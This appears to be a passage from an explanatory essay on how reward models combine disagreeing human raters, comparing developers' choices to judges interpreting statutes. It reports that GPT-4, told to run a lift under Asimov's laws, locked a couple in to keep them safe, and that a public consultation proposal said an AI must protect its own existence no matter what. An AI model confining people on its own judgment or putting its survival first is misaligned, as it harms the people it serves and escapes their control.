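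Another option is to train a small collection of reward models that together reproduce the split among raters. If 60% of raters prefer one response, models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use such a collection: show the user several answers, write a consensus statement, find the model that best matches the user, or pick a model at random. Each model represents a coherent imagined author, and the developer has to choose between them or arrange for someone else to.

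Jury learning instead trains a model to predict how each rater would label a response. The developer then chooses a jury from among the raters, for instance one in which half the members own dogs, and the jurors' predicted votes decide the label. This makes the weight of each group explicit, which is a clear advantage over ordinary training, where the weight depends on who happened to take the labelling job. The method requires information about the raters and enough labels from each to predict the rest. The developer also still has to choose how to settle disagreement, both when selecting the jury and when setting the rule for combining its votes.

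### A lottery between answers

Nash learning from human feedback uses a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, instead of scoring each response. Two policies then compete to write the preferred response, and training looks for a policy that no other can beat on average. That policy, for a single prompt and without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a set of probabilities for choosing between the responses.

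The lottery is most useful when majorities go round in a circle. In an earlier example, 65% of raters preferred X to Y, 75% preferred Y to Z, and 60% preferred Z to X. The maximal lottery writes X half the time, Z 30% of the time and Y 20% of the time. Against a rival that always writes X, it loses whenever it writes Y and wins whenever it writes Z, by margins that cancel out:

0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0

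The same is true against Y and Z. (The margins are differences between the shares on each side, such as 65% − 35% = 30 points.)

These probabilities, however, don't match the shares of raters who ranked X, Y and Z first, which were 40%, 35% and 25%. When one response beats every other by a majority, the lottery always chooses it. In the pet example with five raters, it always chooses the refusal, and the two dissenters have no influence on the answer. Nash learning therefore avoids inventing one consistent author when the majorities form a cycle, but it doesn't protect a minority when there is no cycle.

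Nash learning does better on welfare. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible distortion guarantee, regardless of which pairs raters compared and how strongly the penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. Their short proof uses the fact that no permitted policy can beat the one Nash learning produces. This includes the permitted policy with the highest average utility, which limits how far the Nash policy can fall behind it in average utility.

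The drawback is more complicated training, in which the policy competes against versions of itself. Users also still see one answer at a time, so someone who asks once may get Y and never learn that most raters preferred X to Y.

### Different answers for different people

One lottery for everybody can still serve a group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the lottery depend on which groups a user belongs to. If the groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning on each one separately. But one user may be a parent, a coffee expert and over 65, and 20 overlapping groups can produce about a million combinations, most with hardly any data.

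Their method keeps one lottery for each group and, for each user, blends the lotteries of the groups that user belongs to. After a user makes a comparison, it updates all of that user's groups. It eventually gives every group the guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for the population as a whole. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the penalty allows, distortion within that group approaches 1.

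Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The method was given only one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used the ratings to calculate how satisfied people in six overlapping groups would be. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Mixing the four coffees evenly, with no training, gave 1.12. Ordinary Nash learning, which trains on the preferences of the whole population, therefore left the worst-served group worse off than no training.

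Coffee is very different from chatbot answers. In a second study, a language model playing various characters rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, and distortion for the worst-served group was 1.07, compared with 1.36. This time the even mixture did worst, at 1.74, partly because two of the six explanations were wrong. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a sample of the data, which may have favoured their method. The method's main practical limitation is that the developer must name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Someone whose tastes are unusual for all of their groups may gain little from it.

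Personalised rewards fit each user separately. Halpern and colleagues explain that no user supplies enough labels to train a whole reward model, so these methods learn a few shared components and estimate how much weight each user gives them. In the best case, the scores describe an actual person who can correct them, so no fictional author is needed. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, and they cite calls to limit it.

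Personalisation works best when the answer affects only the person who asked. A user who likes short answers can have them without affecting anyone else. But an owner who thinks a light smack does no harm would get the list of punishments, and the dog would bear the consequences. The developer would still need one rule for all users on what the chatbot may say about hitting animals, and the raters who disagreed about the pet question would disagree about that rule too.

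## Who sets the target, and who answers for it?

A developer that gives every user a personal reward model still needs one rule on what its chatbot may say about hitting animals, but quite possibly nobody will choose that rule deliberately. It can emerge from smaller decisions about raters, candidate responses and software, made by people who may not realise they are affecting the answer about the dog.

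### Six decisions

The table lists these decisions roughly in the order in which they come up.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | How it can change the answer to the pet question |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to recruit | The developer, or a contractor it hires | People in another country may split differently |
| What to tell raters | The developer's researchers, sometimes with extra training from the contractor | "Harmless" could refer to the animal, the user or the company |
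| Whom or what to filter out | The developer | Dropping outlying labels can turn a three-to-two split into a clear preference |
| Which responses to compare | The developer, when it picks the models that write them | Extra copies of the list of punishments can lift the compromise above the refusal |
| How to combine labels | The developer's engineers, often by keeping the usual method | In the five-rater example, all the labels together favour the compromise and majority labels favour the refusal |
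| Which base model to use | The developer, though another company may have trained it | Inherited leanings affect the scores where labels give little guidance |

Raters don't appear in the middle column. They decide single cases, within limits that other people have set.

Contractors and the makers of base models also have some influence, but of those in the table, only the developer could have chosen differently at every step.

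### Does it matter who is asked?

The most detailed evidence on recruitment comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

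Even this light guidance changed what people discussed. Abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up more when the researchers asked for controversy, and recipes and travel when they asked for nothing in particular. Personal background also mattered, though less. After allowing for the type of conversation, 11% of the links tested between a topic and a trait such as age or region were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

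The models' ranking also depended on the subject and the participants. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this variation is probably noise, since rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a lot.

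Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the developer's problem. They repeatedly drew a small panel from a sample meant to represent the American public, let the panel pick its favourite model, and calculated how much other people would like that model. Smaller panels tended to pick worse models. Panels of 100 men chose models that suited the public less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white Americans left non-white participants worse off, but a developer that checked only the average would have approved of these panels because they seemed to do slightly better than mixed panels for the public as a whole.

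Kirk and colleagues also stress that no model had majority support. When shown with three others, the model that did best among Americans had a 45% chance of being the favourite, compared with 25% if people had picked at random. A more important limitation is that the panels chose between finished chatbots, so the experiment shows that recruitment affects who likes the result, but not how much a different pool of raters would change a reward model's scores.

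### What raters do with their discretion

A developer can tell raters to prefer the "safer" response, but the raters still have to decide what safety requires in each case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues call this freedom "alignment discretion" and try to measure it in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025).

Buyl and colleagues start with 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For every pair of responses, GPT-4o judges which one better follows each principle, or says that neither does. On the pet question, "reject cruelty" would favour the refusal and "be helpful" might favour the list, in which case the principles conflict and a rater has to choose between them. If the pair were a polite refusal and a rude one, some principles might favour the polite refusal and none the rude one, which Buyl and colleagues call a consensus. When no principle favours either response, the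 principles are indifferent and don't help the rater choose.

They call a choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. To find out how a rater handles conflicts, they give each principle c a weight w(c), and choose the weights so that

P(rater sides with c over c′) = σ(w(c) − w(c′))

comes as close as possible to the rater's actual choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with principles in place of responses. The weights rank the principles, and the distance between two raters' rankings is the share of pairs of principles that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a distance of 0%, and exactly reversed ones have a distance of 100%.

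The data are the harmlessness labels from Anthropic's 2022 collection and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety collection from Peking University. Principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. The table gives the main results. "Distance" measures how far each ranking of principles is from the one implied by the human raters' general preferences.

| Who or what chose | Against consensus, Anthropic | Against consensus, PKU | Distance, Anthropic | Distance, PKU |
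|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, general preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Raters, "more helpful" | – | 20.0% | – | 25.6% |
| Raters, "safer" | – | 14.0% | – | 32.1% |
| Llama reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama chatbot after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral chatbot after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
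| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The PKU rows for "more helpful" and "safer" provide a rare measurement of how instructions affect the imagined author's priorities. When the question changed from general preference to safety, about a third of the pairs of principles swapped order, roughly twice as many as when a reward model trained on the raters' labels replaced the raters.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong for choices against a consensus. Nobody had shown these raters the 21 principles, which came from a later project, and Anthropic had mostly let its raters decide for themselves what "harmless" meant. A rater who went against the consensus might have had a good reason that the principles don't cover. GPT-4o might also have misapplied a principle, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying one can take discretion. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less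 than 1% of the time, as expected, because GPT-4o had defined the consensus.

The chatbot results are also hard to interpret. RLHF brought neither chatbot's priorities closer to the raters', which Buyl and colleagues take to suggest that human discretion may get lost between the reward model and the policy. But they measured a chatbot's priorities by asking it which of two responses was better. RLHF trains what a chatbot writes, and a small model can write acceptable answers but be poor at judging answers it didn't write. Llama went against the consensus in two thirds of Anthropic's pairs, which is worse than chance and suggests that something was wrong with its judging.

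The reward models' results are more reliable, because reward models are built to score responses. They reproduced most of the raters' priorities, including any that the raters had never stated and the developer had never approved.

### Do clearer rules reduce the disagreement?

A developer that dislikes this much discretion can write its rules down and have a language model apply them, but the rules still need interpreting. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. The city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. Later, under the same laws, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement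 would do more harm than good.

He and colleagues took 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five open language models whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85% of them.

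They then borrowed two remedies from law. Courts read statutes using rules of thumb, called canons, and broader approaches such as keeping close to the text or following its purpose. They turned these into 12 instructions and had all five models follow the same one when applying the five rules that had caused the most disagreement to 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction on how to read the rule, but some instructions barely helped. Almost any instruction reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

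The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, much as a government agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. One language model applied each rule under each of the 12 instructions, and a smaller model proposed new wordings meant to bring the verdicts closer together. He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and, for yes-or-no verdicts, 1 when they split evenly. One dissenter among 12 gives about 0.41. These are the average results on the same 5,000 conversations, with the rules abbreviated.

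| Original rule: a response must… | Revised rule: a response must… | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | not contain anything that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
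| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72% to 95% after small edits. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning.

However, at least three of the revisions change what the rule demands. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe. A strict reader could say the recipe fails to "discourage and oppose" torture, while a relaxed reader would say it complies, but every reader would agree that it doesn't promote torture. So part of the gain probably comes from turning duties into prohibitions that ordinary answers satisfy automatically. A chatbot that changed the subject whenever torture came up might also satisfy the revised rule, which the people who wrote the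 original may not have wanted. He and colleagues accept that agreement among interpreters doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its maker's intent, so somebody still has to decide whether the clearer rule is the right one.

### A handy cover

Judges also have discretion, and their critics accuse them of presenting their own choices as the legislature's. In a lecture printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, Scalia called legislative intent "a handy cover for judicial intent". He argued that a judge who must follow what legislators meant, and not just what they enacted, can do no better than ask what a wise and intelligent person should have meant, and that the judge will usually conclude that such a person would have agreed with the judge.

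His main example is a Supreme Court case from 1892. A New York church had hired an Englishman as its rector, and a federal statute made it illegal to bring foreigners into the country under contract for "labor or service of any kind". The Court admitted that the words covered the rector, but held that Congress had meant to keep out only manual workers. It used the last seven pages of its opinion to explain that Americans are a religious people. But the statute made exceptions for actors, lecturers and singers, who would not have needed them if it had applied only to manual work.

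Scalia allowed that a judge who does this may be acting out of "self-delusion", sincerely looking for the legislature's view but finding his own.

Manning thinks intent scepticism has the advantage of forcing people to defend their methods of interpretation on "openly normative grounds" instead of arguing over whose method finds the real intention. Doerfler thinks that treating intent as a fiction also limits what an interpreter may claim. If Congress has no hidden intentions, a judge can't justify a surprising reading by saying that an obscure committee procedure revealed one. Victoria Nourse's *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (2012) describes intent as an injunction to judges about judging, which would make it a reminder that the law they apply isn't theirs.

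Scalia's method gives this reply some support. He assumed that a legislature knows all its earlier laws when it passes a new one, and he openly called this a fiction. The assumption still restrained him, because he had to read a new statute to fit the old ones whether or not he liked the result. An imagined author can restrain a judge in this way if the judge says in advance what that author knows and keeps to it in later cases.

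Judges who admit to using a fiction may no longer be hiding their power, but they still have it, and Scalia objected to that too. Some scholars openly propose that judges update old statutes to suit present needs. He called these scholars honest but rejected their proposals, because unelected judges would still be making the law.

### What developers can hide behind

Developers can use the phrase "human preferences" in much the same way. Suppose a company trains on all the labels from the five raters in the earlier example, and its chatbot learns to say that a light tap does little harm. When an animal charity complains, the company replies that its raters preferred this answer. This is partly true, because the compromise had the best overall record against the alternatives, but three of the five raters preferred the flat refusal. The compromise won because of how the company combined the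 labels and which responses it chose to compare.

Coyne warns of a similar problem he calls "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public but keeps much of the control, for example by removing raters who disagree with its staff. If the chatbot then causes harm, part of the responsibility appears to have passed to the raters, although the developer made most of the important choices.

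Coyne presents this as a risk and doesn't document a company that has escaped blame this way. InstructGPT, the best-known early project, is a poor example because OpenAI's researchers wrote in the paper that they were partly aligning the model to their own preferences. Self-delusion may be more common. An engineer who keeps the usual loss function probably doesn't think of it as a voting rule, and may believe the scores are just what the raters said.

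Developers could follow Manning's advice and openly acknowledge the fiction. A company could say that its reward model represents an imagined person built from particular raters, instructions and a base model, and explain what she does when the raters disagree. It could also promise, for example, that she never goes against a preference all the raters share, or that she treats dogs and cats alike unless there is a reason not to. Outsiders could then check whether the company kept these promises. This would constrain a developer more than a general appeal to human preferences does, but only if outsiders can see the labels and query the scores.

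It is less clear that developers should keep all the responsibility by making every choice themselves. Coyne sees the appeal, since everyone knows whom to blame if raters only apply the developer's view. He also thinks a company has a fair claim to decide style, such as whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral. But he worries that letting developers decide on political controversies would give a few unelected people too much power, and he would prefer binding input from the public.

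Coyne suggests that sharing decisions with raters also spreads responsibility to some degree. That seems right for the content of a decision, but much less so for the process behind it. A company that lets a public panel decide what its chatbot may say about hitting pets has still chosen the panel, written the question and released the product. It can answer for those choices even if it would have voted the other way.

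### Reasons, appeals and repeal

Courts have safeguards that work even when a judge is not candid. A judge normally has to publish reasons, the losing side can appeal, and the legislature can amend the statute if it dislikes the result. He et al. add that American courts can strike down a law for being too vague, and that precedent limits how later judges can read a law. They find that training from written principles has no comparable protections, and reward models trained on human labels have few.

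An ordinary reward model gives no reasons, and the critiques that some generative ones write normally don't bind their later scores.

Nobody can really appeal, either. A rater isn't told when other raters' labels outweigh theirs, and a user sees the chatbot's answer but not the score that shaped it. A thumbs-down button is perhaps the closest thing to an appeal, but clicking it just adds one more label, which the developer doesn't have to answer or even read.

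Repeal is the legal safeguard with the clearest counterpart in reward modeling, since a developer can quickly retrain the reward model or write a rule that overrides it. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop slowly, one case at a time, which gives courts a chance to catch errors, while a flaw in a reward model can affect millions of conversations at once. Corrections can also spread quickly because a new version can replace the old one everywhere, whereas courts have no such way to undo thousands of old judgments.

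But when Congress amends a statute, it overrules a separate institution. He and colleagues compare writing principles for a model to legislation, applying them to adjudication, and training on the results to enforcement. A single company usually controls all three. It can change its reward model whenever it likes, even one that faithfully represents the raters, but nobody outside the company can force a correction through this process. Outside review would be closer to what courts have. Buyl and colleagues propose that developers report measures of discretion when they release models and datasets, which reviewers could then examine.

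### Published rules and public votes

Written specifications give outsiders something to read. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, for example, and Anthropic publishes its constitution for Claude.

A written specification makes responsibility much clearer than anonymous labels do. The developer wrote the document, so if a chatbot follows it and the result is bad, the developer can't blame its raters. Users can also compare the chatbot's behaviour with the text, though broad wording makes this harder because several answers may fit a rule such as the one about minimising threats to humanity. He and colleagues accept that broad standards can be better than rigid rules when nobody can foresee the cases. They think such standards are riskier without institutions that can catch bad interpretations, and so far the main institution is the developer itself. A specification describes how the developer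 wants a model to behave, but the developer still decides how to turn it into training data, whose judgments to use and what to do when two values conflict.

Public consultations could move some of these choices outside the company. For Collective Constitutional AI, a project that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 principles and cast over 38,000 votes on them. The principles that enough people in each opinion group agreed with went into a public constitution, which the organisers then reworded for training.

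According to He and colleagues, participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that nobody should train it on the principles of "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Another proposal said an AI must protect its own existence no matter what. The organisers used several methods to filter out conflicts and unserious entries, but some conflicts remained. Filtering was necessary, but it let the organisers decide which proposals were unserious and which were just unpopular. They also set the threshold. The rewording can matter too, as the revised rule on torture shows. He and colleagues note that the process leaves no equivalent of the committee reports and debates that help courts interpret an unclear statute, so a model that applies the constitution can rely only on the final wording.

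How organisers put the question also matters. He and colleagues describe a study in which people chose rules for AI without knowing how those rules would affect them personally. This made participants more concerned about fairness and more willing to protect the worst-off. There are good philosophical arguments for asking people to choose this way, but someone has to accept them before the consultation starts.

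Better surveys will not remove this problem. Manning discusses a survey that asked 137 congressional staff who should resolve major questions that a statute leaves open. Three fifths said they intended Congress, rather than government agencies, to resolve them. Manning replies that a judge would still need a theory of whose views count and how to combine them. Similarly, a developer that found 60% of the public against any advice on hitting pets would still have to decide whether 60% is enough to justify a refusal, and whether dog owners' views should count for more.
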